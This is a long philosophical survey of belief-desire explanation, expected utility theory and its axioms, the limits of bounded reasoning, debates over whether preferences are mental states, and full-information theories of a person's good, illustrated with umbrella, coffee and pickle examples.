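# Belief-desire psychology and idealised preference theory as models of agency, and their limits under bounded reasoning

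## Beliefs, desires and preferences, and what limits real agents

Belief-desire psychology is the view that a desire for something, together with a belief about how to get it, causes an action and makes it intelligible. Idealised preference theories model or judge an agent by the preferences it would have if those preferences were complete, consistent and fully thought through. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person. Philosophers of action use beliefs and desires to explain what somebody did. Decision theorists and economists represent beliefs as probabilities and desires as numerical utilities, and ask which option someone with those beliefs and desires should choose.

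Both approaches are easiest to state for an agent who can list every possibility that matters and think without using time or effort. People are bounded agents, with limited time, memory, computing power and awareness. Philosophers disagree about whether these limits are only a practical problem, which can be ignored when asking what rationality requires, or a reason to change the theory.

### Explaining an action by a belief and a desire

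A woman leaving for work takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it may rain and that the umbrella will keep the rain off. The explanation needs both the desire and the beliefs. If she did not mind getting wet, her belief about the umbrella would give her no reason to carry it, and if she thought the umbrella was broken, she would look for another way to stay dry. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends a strong version of this model, in which beliefs and desires are the only essential elements in motivation. On this view, intentions, moods and decisions either reduce to beliefs and desires or belong to some other level of explanation.

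The division of labour between belief and desire goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning uncovers what causes what, but this knowledge doesn't motivate a person unless she already cares about the cause or the effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. Hume concluded that reason cannot hold back an impulse either, because only another impulse can do that and reason cannot produce one. He therefore took what people call a struggle between reason and passion to be a struggle between passions, some of which, such as benevolence or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

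This account also limits how far anyone can criticise a desire. Hume held that a passion cannot be false because it is not a copy of anything. He allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, but even then he thought the fault lay in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. But on Hume's view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error of reason. Decision theory keeps much of this restraint. Thoma notes in the survey *Decision Theory* that the standard version prescribes nothing about the content of a person's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences.

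Hume took it for granted that passions cause actions. But *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries held that a reason could not cause anything. On their view, someone who says that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude is not claiming that the decision caused him to kneel.

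Davidson started from the pair of belief and desire. A person who acts for a reason has some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a craving, a moral conviction, a sense of duty) and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. The pair justifies the action in the thin sense that, from her point of view, there was something to be said for it. But a pair can justify an action without explaining it. Suppose the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and knows that the umbrella would help, but takes it because she has promised to return it to a colleague. Her wish to stay dry would have justified taking it, but it is not why she took it. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on differs from the other reason she had because it caused the action.

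Davidson then answered two standing objections. Some philosophers held that beliefs and desires can't be causes because they are states, and only events can be causes. Davidson replied that we often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that the onset of a desire is an event anyway. Others objected that causes require laws and that no strict law links reasons to actions. He agreed that there is no such law but denied that this mattered, since we can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. His argument persuaded most of the field, but it falls short of a proof because it rests on the lack of a good rival account of the "because" that connects reasons to actions.

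Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires with a metaphor, direction of fit. A belief ought to change to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If the woman believes it is dry outside and then sees rain, she should give up the belief, but the rain doesn't make it a mistake to want dry weather. In 1994, Michael Smith tried to state the difference without metaphor. He proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and to dispose her to bring p about.

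Petersson doubts Smith's definition, citing Hume's remark that a thing's absence sometimes strengthens and sometimes weakens our affection for it. Some desires therefore fade when their object is missing. He adds states such as happiness, which a person is disposed to stay in while she perceives that she has what she wants. Hume's remark counts directly against the definition. Happiness seems a weaker objection, because Smith's condition concerns what happens when the object is absent. Petersson suspects that the metaphor appeals to philosophers because it carries the norm that beliefs must answer to the facts and basic desires need not. He keeps the belief-desire model without relying on the metaphor.

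### Preferences, states and outcomes

A belief-desire pair gives one reason for an action. Most choices involve several reasons, and Davidson conceded that his scheme offers no way of weighing them. Decision theorists supply the weights, using preference as their basic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains preference as a comparative attitude. To prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. She strictly prefers B (A ≺ B) if A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, and she is indifferent (A ∼ B) if both hold.

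Since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), decision theorists have usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the agent's options, and the columns are states of the world, which are conditions that matter to her but that she does not control. Each cell describes the outcome of an option in a given state, in every respect she cares about. Suppose the woman puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and values the four outcomes as follows.

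| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | mostly dry: 6 | dry, with something to carry: 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it | soaked: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 7 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

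Taking the umbrella gives 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the option with the higher sum, so she should take the umbrella. With these values, that is true whenever the chance of rain is above one quarter.

The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. If the 10 is replaced with 20, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 14 and is much better than taking it. The calculation therefore cannot use numbers that record only a ranking (ordinal utilities). Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances between utilities with lotteries. In this example, we can set "soaked" at 0 and "dry, hands free" at 10. We then offer the woman a choice between a dry walk with the umbrella for certain and a lottery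 over those two extremes, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives an 80 per cent chance of "dry, hands free", a dry walk with the umbrella is worth 8.

### What the axioms prove

The lottery method assumes that the agent values lotteries by their expected utility, which is the claim in question. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this assumption by starting from preferences alone and imposing four axioms on them.

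- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is no better than one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.

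They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. A representation theorem such as this one shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not show that agents calculate expected utilities, and people disagree about whether the utilities measure real strengths of desire or merely summarise a pattern of preference.

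Each axiom has its critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions completeness by asking whether a rational person must be able to compare a world in which two more people can read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Many theorists think she need not, though most of them follow Richard Jeffrey in asking that she be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. Defenders of transitivity appeal to money pumps, in which an agent with intransitive preferences makes a series of trades that each look acceptable to her but together leave her with something she likes less than what she started with. Continuity seems to imply that one should risk one's life for ten dollars if the risk is small enough. People already take such risks when they cross the street to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill, so the implication is less implausible than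 it sounds.

The best-known counterexample, which Maurice Allais devised in 1953, is to independence. In a draw from 100 tickets, a person can choose either $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. Removing the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets from both options leaves a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. This violates independence, under which a prize common to both options should not affect the choice, and no utility function fits both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports more generally that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory. This is a problem for using the theory to predict behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against the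 theory as an account of how people ought to choose, because people who depart from a standard may be making mistakes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, which he defined as functions from states to outcomes. He required the agent to rank every such function, including ones that nobody could perform. Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions and did not require the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. He weighted each outcome by the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act.

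### What the table takes for granted

The multiplication in the umbrella example takes a few seconds, but only because somebody has already drawn up the table. The table has to include every relevant state. Suppose the rain sometimes comes with wind that breaks umbrellas, so the 0.3 chance of rain splits into 0.2 for calm rain and 0.1 for windy rain, and a broken umbrella is no better than none. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 for leaving it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Omitting an option can also lead to a worse choice. A light raincoat worth 7 in the rain and 9 in the dry would score 8.4, more than either listed option.

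The outcomes need a full description too. Thoma reports a test from the decision theorist James Joyce, under which a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "Dry, with something to carry" fails if the woman tends to leave umbrellas on trains. Few everyday descriptions would pass, so decision theorists distinguish between the vast table that includes everything and the small tables that people can actually use.

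Adding detail to the outcomes can also weaken the axioms, which forbid almost nothing if every distinction counts. Transitivity forbids a cycle such as a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ a, but an agent with these preferences can always claim that a compared with b is a different outcome from a compared with c. Relabelling the outcomes this way removes the cycle. John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only when an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. This may well be right, but whoever draws up the table then needs a view about which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the axioms do not provide one.

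The values must exist before the choice, but if someone asks the woman at exactly what odds she would swap a dry walk with an umbrella for a gamble between getting soaked and walking with free hands, she may have no answer or make one up on the spot.

The calculations must also take no time or effort. Each further yes-or-no question about the world doubles the number of columns in the decision table, so ten independent questions give 1,024 columns and twenty give more than a million. The number of acts in Savage's theory grows even faster, because every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act. Four outcomes and two states already give sixteen acts, including getting soaked whether or not it rains.

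### Two ways of falling short

When the wind does not occur to the woman, she has limited awareness. She cannot take a relevant possibility into account because she has not thought of it, so her decision table is missing a row, a column or some detail of an outcome. An agent with limited reasoning has everything in the table but has not worked out what follows from it. A chess player, for example, knows the rules, and the rules fix the consequences of every move, but she cannot trace them all. Mentioning the wind would solve the woman's problem, but no single reminder would help the chess player, who needs time and computing power.

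Limited awareness also differs from ordinary uncertainty. The woman is uncertain about rain, but her table has a column for it and gives it a probability. Even a state she has considered and ruled out has a column, with probability zero. But the table has no column for a state she has never thought of, and changing the probabilities of the listed states can't add one.

People with limited reasoning can't exhaustively check whether their beliefs meet even the seemingly modest demand of consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with an example from Christopher Cherniak. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, a complete check would cover about 1.4 tredecillion cases, a number with 43 digits, and would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only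 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2 to the power 140, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.) The example doesn't settle whether people should still aim for consistency, or how much of it they could achieve with less exhaustive methods.

Human memory makes the limits harder to separate. George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later estimates are as low as four, so much of what a person knows is out of mind when she makes a choice. Recalling some facts can also make others harder to recall. In an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod (1999), people studied twenty facts about an invented island, and those who then practised ten of them remembered the other ten less well than people who had practised none. A possibility that someone knows about but fails to recall is missing from her table, although more effort might bring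 it back. Thinking can therefore remove some unawareness, but only when the relevant material is already in her memory.

The two limits are still worth separating, because a theory can deal with one and ignore the other. It can penalise computation while assuming that the agent knows all her options, or allow for new possibilities while assuming that she reasons perfectly about the old ones. How much either limit matters also depends on what the theory is used for. Thoma distinguishes between using it to guide a choice, to judge one afterwards and to interpret what somebody did. An agent who is bad at calculating expected utilities might do better by a simple rule of thumb. In that case, the theory could be a sound standard for judging her choices even though it is a poor method for making them.

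Defenders of the standard model use it to describe consistent choice, without claiming that anyone fills in the table. Full-information accounts identify what is good for someone with what she would want, or want for herself, if she were fully informed and reasoned well. Some decision theorists extend the formal model to awareness growth, in which an agent starts to consider possibilities she had not considered before. Two other approaches take account of the time and effort that thinking takes. They are Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a threshold, and the later notion of bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run. Planning theorists add intentions to beliefs and desires, as commitments that settle what to do and guide further reasoning. Others hold that people form and revise their ends while they deliberate,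 so that the values in the table are partly a product of the choice. The most sceptical theorists give up the search for a single ideal. Much of the dispute is about whether people have settled preferences before they choose, whether gaps in an agent's preferences expose her to a sure loss, and whether there is one ideal for all limited agents to approximate.

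## The standard model defended: preferences as a description of consistent choice

Some defenders of the standard model see it as a precise version of what everyone already believes about why people act. Others treat it as a compact description of consistent choices, or as a standard for judging choices however people arrive at them. Defenders rarely claim that people work through decision tables in their heads. The first two defences conflict, because if preferences merely summarise what someone chooses, they can't explain her choice in the way that a wish to stay dry explains why she takes an umbrella.

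In *Radical interpretation*, the best-known appeal to common sense, Lewis (1974) held that decision theory, without its technical frills, sets out the consequences of some well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. He called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". One platitude is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Decision theory adds degrees of belief and desire, so that a strong desire with a small chance of success can be weighed against a weak desire with a large one. On this view, anyone who explains why a colleague took an umbrella is already using a rough form of the theory.

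Lewis used the theory to address a problem about interpretation. He supposed that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts could settle what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. The common-sense theory narrows the answers, because whatever we ascribe to Karl must have him acting more or less sensibly on his beliefs and desires. As Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the theory thereby implicitly defines "belief" and "desire", and Lewis also used it to make the empirical claim that most human beings have states that roughly fit it.

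Choices alone don't determine what a person believes and desires. A woman carrying an umbrella may think rain likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet. Lewis therefore counted only some systems of belief and desire as possible. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that anyone who relies on the existing representation theorems to show that we can infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices faces three options, each of which rules out that inference.

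### A standard for choices and a procedure for making them

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz argues that expected utility theory specifies which act an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires, and leaves open how she comes to choose it. This is a reply to the common objection that nobody could do the calculations. Someone walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem. The theory requires only that what she does has an expected utility at least as high as that of anything else she could have done, whether or not she considered each alternative and worked out its expected utility.

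Calculating can even be the wrong thing to do. Suppose a walker can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which is better and then do that. If turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and stopping to calculate reduces the value of the outcome by 1, then calculating is worth 9, which is less than turning left at once. An agent who reasons perfectly already knows everything that follows from her evidence, so she would learn nothing by calculating and would end up worse off.

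Real people need some other way of finding the better option, and Schwarz points to habits and plans. Once the shopper has decided to buy soap, she usually does best to carry on, and she needs to reconsider only if she learns something surprising or her basic values change. The same is true of brushing one's teeth every morning. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would probably ruin the performance. On this account, habits and rules of thumb are ways of maximising expected utility with little computation, so evidence that people use them is not by itself evidence against the theory.

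This defence depends partly on allowing that people can value a habit or a plan for its own sake, which makes sticking to it more likely to be the best option. Some people surely do value their routines. But if a theorist adds this value whenever someone acts out of habit, no habit can count as a mistake, and the claim that habits maximise expected utility becomes empty.

Schwarz does not claim that people always succeed. He imagines offering someone £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic that the person already accepts, so an ideal agent would collect the money, but almost nobody else would. The theory can still correctly identify "181 and 457" as the best thing to say. That does not settle whether someone who could not have found the answer in time has chosen badly, or whether any limited agent could behave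 as if she were optimising, given that parts of the model are computationally intractable.

### States of mind or patterns of choice

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a preference is. On the mentalistic reading, it is a state of mind that helps to cause a choice. Daniel Hausman takes it to be a total comparative evaluation, in which the agent ranks one option above another in light of everything she considers relevant. Richard Bradley similarly treats it as an all-things-considered judgement. On the behavioural reading, to say that someone prefers coffee to tea is just to say that she chooses coffee, or would choose it, when she can have either. Utilities then describe her pattern of choices in numbers.

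The behavioural reading is still common in economics, and its main attraction is its generality. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, craving or a sense of duty as well as after long thought, and that researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons. A theorist who takes preferences to be patterns of choice can use the same mathematics for all these agents without knowing what happens inside them, as long as they respond consistently to what they register about their options.

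Such a description can also explain a choice in a thin sense, because a choice is less puzzling when it fits a wider pattern. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared this kind of description to a map of England, which helps people understand the terrain even though the map-makers drew it from the terrain alone. But the pattern doesn't tell us why the person chose as she did, as a belief-desire explanation is supposed to.

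In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict form of the behavioural reading. They held that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, answer by comparing economics with other sciences. They argue that physicists have repeatedly found ways to detect things that earlier generations could not, so economists have no good reason to permanently fix what counts as evidence. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists use pots and pans to support theories about how people lived.

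Dietrich and List conclude that we should treat preferences as we treat electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because the best theory of the traces in a cloud chamber requires them. Likewise, if the best theory of choice requires preferences as mental states, we should accept that they exist too. This is a good answer to the claim that unobservable states have no place in economics. It is harder to establish whether the best theory of choice does require the particular mental states that decision theorists call preferences.

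### What Thoma drinks in the morning

Thoma argues that it does not. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that she drank coffee because she prefers its taste, and drank tea because she had an important meeting and thought tea would leave her less nervous. The desires in these ordinary belief-desire explanations have coarse objects, such as tasting coffee or keeping calm, which recur in many situations.

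The flatmate then tries to build a decision-theoretic model. If the only outcomes are "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she strictly prefers coffee to tea on the first day and tea to coffee on the second, and no consistent ranking allows both. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted.

He has to describe the outcomes in finer detail, unless he stipulates that her preferences changed overnight or that she acted against them on one of the days. The description must include the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings, it must also include how good the coffee is, whether she is late, whether the milk is running low and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. Thoma's choices become consistent only at this level of detail, so if preferences are mental states, they are attitudes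 to these long descriptions.

Such attitudes would explain very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another. If we ask why she picked the new card and she answers "because I preferred it", we learn almost nothing. We want to know whether the card completes a set, helps in a later game or is just prettier. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card and the situation does not help, because we still can't tell which features she chose the card for and which she put up with.

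A theorist can sometimes infer an ordinary desire from many such preferences. If Thoma drinks tea whenever she has a meeting, we can infer that she wants to stay calm. But we can infer this equally well from her choices. A mentalist might object that choices are a less reliable guide, since people sometimes act against their preferences. Thoma replies that in those cases the preference does not explain the choice anyway, and that in all other cases the choice is just as good a guide.

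She also doubts that people usually have such finely described attitudes. Suppose that on an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of delicious coffee. She has never compared "coffee on a day when I have no meeting and am not late and there is enough milk" with the corresponding tea. If she had had a meeting, she would have stopped and chosen tea. Her choices therefore fit a consistent pattern, although she never formed an attitude to the full description.

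Nothing seems to be wrong with her choice. She intends to drink coffee, and she does so for a reason. Making coffee means she leaves the house five minutes later. The full description includes this delay because it matters on some days, but she does not intend it. The choice can also be rational. If the taste matters more to her than any worry about caffeine, coffee best serves her desires on balance, even if she has not weighed them. Thoma cites evidence that people are often more satisfied with their decisions when they have not gone through their reasons first.

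Defenders of mental preferences could say that she weighed everything unconsciously, since something must stop her from making coffee on the day of a meeting. Thoma accepts that some such process may take place, but sees no need to suppose that it produces the choice by first producing an overall attitude. Consistency does not require such an attitude either, because people may have learned or evolved habits that keep them from choosing in ways others could exploit.

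If this is right, preference theory is not a quantified version of belief-desire psychology. The platitudes are about desires, such as wanting coffee or wanting to keep calm. The model instead contains a ranking of detailed outcomes, from which someone may be able to infer those desires. Such inferences can be useful, for instance when an economist notices from sales figures that buyers respond to some feature of a product. But the inferred desire explains the purchases, and the ranking is evidence for that desire.

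### How a mentalist can answer

Mentalists such as Hausman can reply that every useful model is an idealisation. To explain two mornings, the flatmate needs to distinguish only four outcomes: coffee or tea, each with or without a meeting. These are simple enough for people to have attitudes to. The model will fail on the day Thoma has a sore throat, but the flatmate can add that detail when it matters. Thoma grants that simple models can work in a narrow range of cases. She objects to the wider claim that people have such attitudes whenever their choices are consistent, and this reply doesn't answer that objection.

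The mentalist can also reply that the point about detail applies equally to the behavioural theorist. We observe only that a woman drinks coffee on one day and tea on another. Her behaviour doesn't show which features mattered, so the behavioural theorist has to decide how finely to describe it, and will be just as surprised by the sore throat.

Beliefs cause a further difficulty for the behavioural reading. Suppose someone drinks tea because she wrongly thinks the coffee has run out. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers tea. Thoma deals with such cases by describing the options as the agent sees them, so the drinker chose tea believing it was her only option. Thoma accepts that this brings belief, a mental state, back into the theory, but she regards the concession as small because preference is still just choice. Mentalists reply that most of the choices in the theory are hypothetical,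 and that a standing disposition to choose coffee if one believed it was available looks very much like a preference in the mentalistic sense.

Whether a preference is a mental state depends on what makes something a mental state. Functionalists such as Dietrich and List hold that a state is a preference if it plays the role of a preference in producing behaviour, even if the person never consciously formed it. The sleepy coffee drinker could then have preferences after all. But Clarke (2020) argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, and that there is no sharp line between the mental and behavioural readings of preference. If so, functionalists can still call preferences mental states, but in doing so they say little that a behavioural theorist would deny.

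Thoma's argument is strongest against the idea that preferences are conscious judgements, since people choose well without judging every detail. It is less decisive against functionalists, who never required such judgements. But the trading card example is a problem for both kinds of mentalist, because a preference for the whole outcome leaves out which features attracted the child. The comparison with electrons supports ordinary desires better than preferences over complete outcomes, because the desires explain more.

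### Too many outcomes to rank

The number of possible outcomes is a separate problem for the view that agents store their preferences, because no agent could store a ranking of them all. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, supposes that only 300 yes-or-no features of the world matter to an agent. This is generous to the theory, since many features, such as distance, come in degrees. Each feature doubles the number of possible outcomes, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. By comparison, Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

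Even thirty features cause trouble, because they give 1,073,741,824 combinations, as Poole notes in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*. Recording an arbitrary ranking of that many items takes about 30 billion bits, while Pollock cites an estimate of roughly a billion bits for the storage capacity of the human brain. Poole adds that features usually depend on one another, so some combinations can't occur. But even if only one in 2²⁰⁰ of Pollock's combinations could occur, 2¹⁰⁰ would remain, which is more than 10³⁰.

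Pollock's later book *Thinking about Acting* (2006) therefore calls it "computationally impossible" for the values that people use in decisions to rest on preferences. Pollock allows that people have preferences, but argues that they must compute them from something more compact.

The obvious candidate is a set of weights. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the value of an outcome, regardless of the others, an agent can store one number for each feature and add up those that are present:

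V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and xᵢ is 1 if the outcome has the feature and 0 if it does not. Three hundred numbers then replace 2³⁰⁰, and comparing two outcomes takes only a few hundred additions. Schwarz gives a smaller example, in which a robot that cares about every combination of 20 features would need 2²⁰ values, over a million. If the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, the robot needs only 40 values, one for the presence and one for the absence of each feature.

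A bare ranking does not allow this shortcut. Someone may know that she prefers a holiday to a new coat and the coat to a concert, but this order does not settle whether she would rather have the holiday or both the coat and the concert. To add values, she needs to know how far apart they are. Decision theorists usually derive utilities from preferences, but Pollock thinks that an agent with limited memory has to store numbers and derive her preferences from them.

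The shortcut also fails when features interact. In Pollock's example, a friend offers someone a dish of vanilla ice cream on condition that they eat a dill pickle first. Suppose the person quite likes pickles and values the four possibilities as follows.

| | No ice cream | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| No pickle | 0 | 6 |
| Pickle first | 1 | 2 |

If the values added up, the pickle and the ice cream together would be worth 1 + 6 = 7, but she values them at only 2. No set of weights for the two features can reproduce even the order of her preferences. The pickle's weight would have to be positive to fit the left-hand column, where a pickle is better than nothing, and negative to fit the right-hand column, where the ice cream is better without it.

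Pollock deals with such cases by storing exceptions. The agent adds up the separate values unless she has stored a value for the combination, which she uses instead. Here she needs only one extra entry, which gives 2 for the pickle followed by ice cream. With 300 features, there are 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, so the method saves space only if most features do not interact. Pollock assumes that features are normally independent. That seems reasonable for the taste of breakfast and the colour of the front door, but less so for health, money and free time, each of which can change how much the others are worth.

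An expected utility calculation also needs probabilities for the outcomes, and storing these raises the same problem as storing values. Schwarz shows how facts about what depends on what can reduce the number of probabilities the agent must store. On a warm day, a window is more likely to be open and people are more likely to be out on the street. If we already know whether it is warm, and learning whether the window is open would not change the probability that people are out, then five numbers are enough to fix the probabilities of all eight combinations of the three facts. Without that independence, seven are needed. The saving grows quickly with more facts, but again only when most of them do not depend directly on most of the others.

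None of this refutes the axioms. The behavioural theorist does not assume that anyone stores a ranking, and can say that the agent would choose consistently if she faced the options. But completeness then becomes a claim about how she would choose between any two of about 10⁹⁰ outcomes, almost none of which she will ever meet. Her actual choices can test only a tiny part of that claim. The rest depends on whatever inside her would produce the other choices, which the behavioural reading deliberately leaves out.

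### What the behavioural reading gives up

The limits of defining preference as choice, or as a disposition to choose, matter most when someone is trying to make up her mind. Someone choosing between two jobs may ask herself which she prefers, hoping that the answer will help her decide. On this definition, she has only asked herself what she is going to do. The consistency conditions won't settle the matter either, because they restrict patterns of choice, and someone who has made no similar choice before can take either job without breaking them.

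The behavioural reading is also little help to her with possibilities she has missed. Under Thoma's version, the theorist describes the options as the agent sees them. If a woman never considers that wind might break her umbrella, her decision table leaves wind out, and her choice to take the umbrella can be perfectly consistent. This helps in predicting what she will do, but the description gives her no reason to look out of the window before she leaves, and no guidance on how long to spend looking.

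Schwarz's separation of standard from procedure leaves the same gap. The fact that "181 and 457" has the highest expected utility doesn't help the person with ten seconds to factorise 82,717. She has to decide whether to start dividing, make a guess or let the money go before she knows the answer. Pollock starts from this problem in *Thinking about Acting*. He asks what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", rather than what he should do if he were an ideal agent.

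## Preferences under full information and unlimited reflection

Someone who can't decide between two jobs might ask which she would want if she knew what each was like. On full-information accounts, the answer settles which job is better for her. Most defenders of these accounts are subjectivists. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjectivists think a desire of the right sort makes something good for a person, rather than just reliably indicating that it is good.

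Subjectivists need some way to correct desires, because people are often disappointed when they get what they want. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix it from a bottle of petrol, so he is wrong only about the means. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In another, someone has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Mill had already proposed that the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick later tied a person's good to what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

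### What each theory corrects

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. No therapist suggests what the person should want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-information theories of individual good*, quotes Brandt's summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

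*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a post in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose he would already prefer it if not for an attachment to Harvard's name that he picked up from his parents. If thinking repeatedly about how little the name adds to his daily life would remove the attachment, on Brandt's view he has a rational preference for the new post.

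In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that this test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Repeated exposure to facts weakens a desire by association, much as it might weaken a phobia, so a craving too deeply rooted for any fact to shift would count as rational under the test. Piper also objects that Brandt claims to rely on what repeated reflection would actually do to a desire, though nobody has gone through the process. This objection is weaker, since we can know that a glass would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does.

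Brandt also limited the facts to those that the science of the person's own day could supply. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. Someone who took up cigarettes in 1900 could have reviewed all the available evidence and still wanted to smoke. Her desire seems rational, but smoking was still bad for her.

Peter Railton removed this limit in two 1986 papers, "Moral Realism" and "Facts and Values". His idealised person has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, makes no errors of reasoning and always takes suitable means to his ends. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him.

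In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis idealised the imagination instead. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully and accurately as possible. Sobel points out that this doesn't require knowing every truth, because many truths don't help one imagine what an option would be like. Michael Smith questioned the appeal to second-order desires. If a smoker strongly wants a cigarette and only mildly wishes he didn't want it, a follower of Hume has no obvious reason to favour the milder desire.

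Smith's own account, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), requires the most of the four. His fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes revising her desires until they form a coherent and unified set. Smith expected all fully rational people to want the same things for any given situation. The other three theories do not depend on such agreement.

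### Why the informed self gives advice

Railton identified Lonnie's good with what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want or pursue, rather than what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because the two can differ. The actual Lonnie needs doctors, guidebooks and second opinions, which are of no use to someone who knows everything. Complete knowledge could also change his tastes. After learning to hear everything in a string quartet, he might want to spend every evening at concerts that would bore him as he is now.

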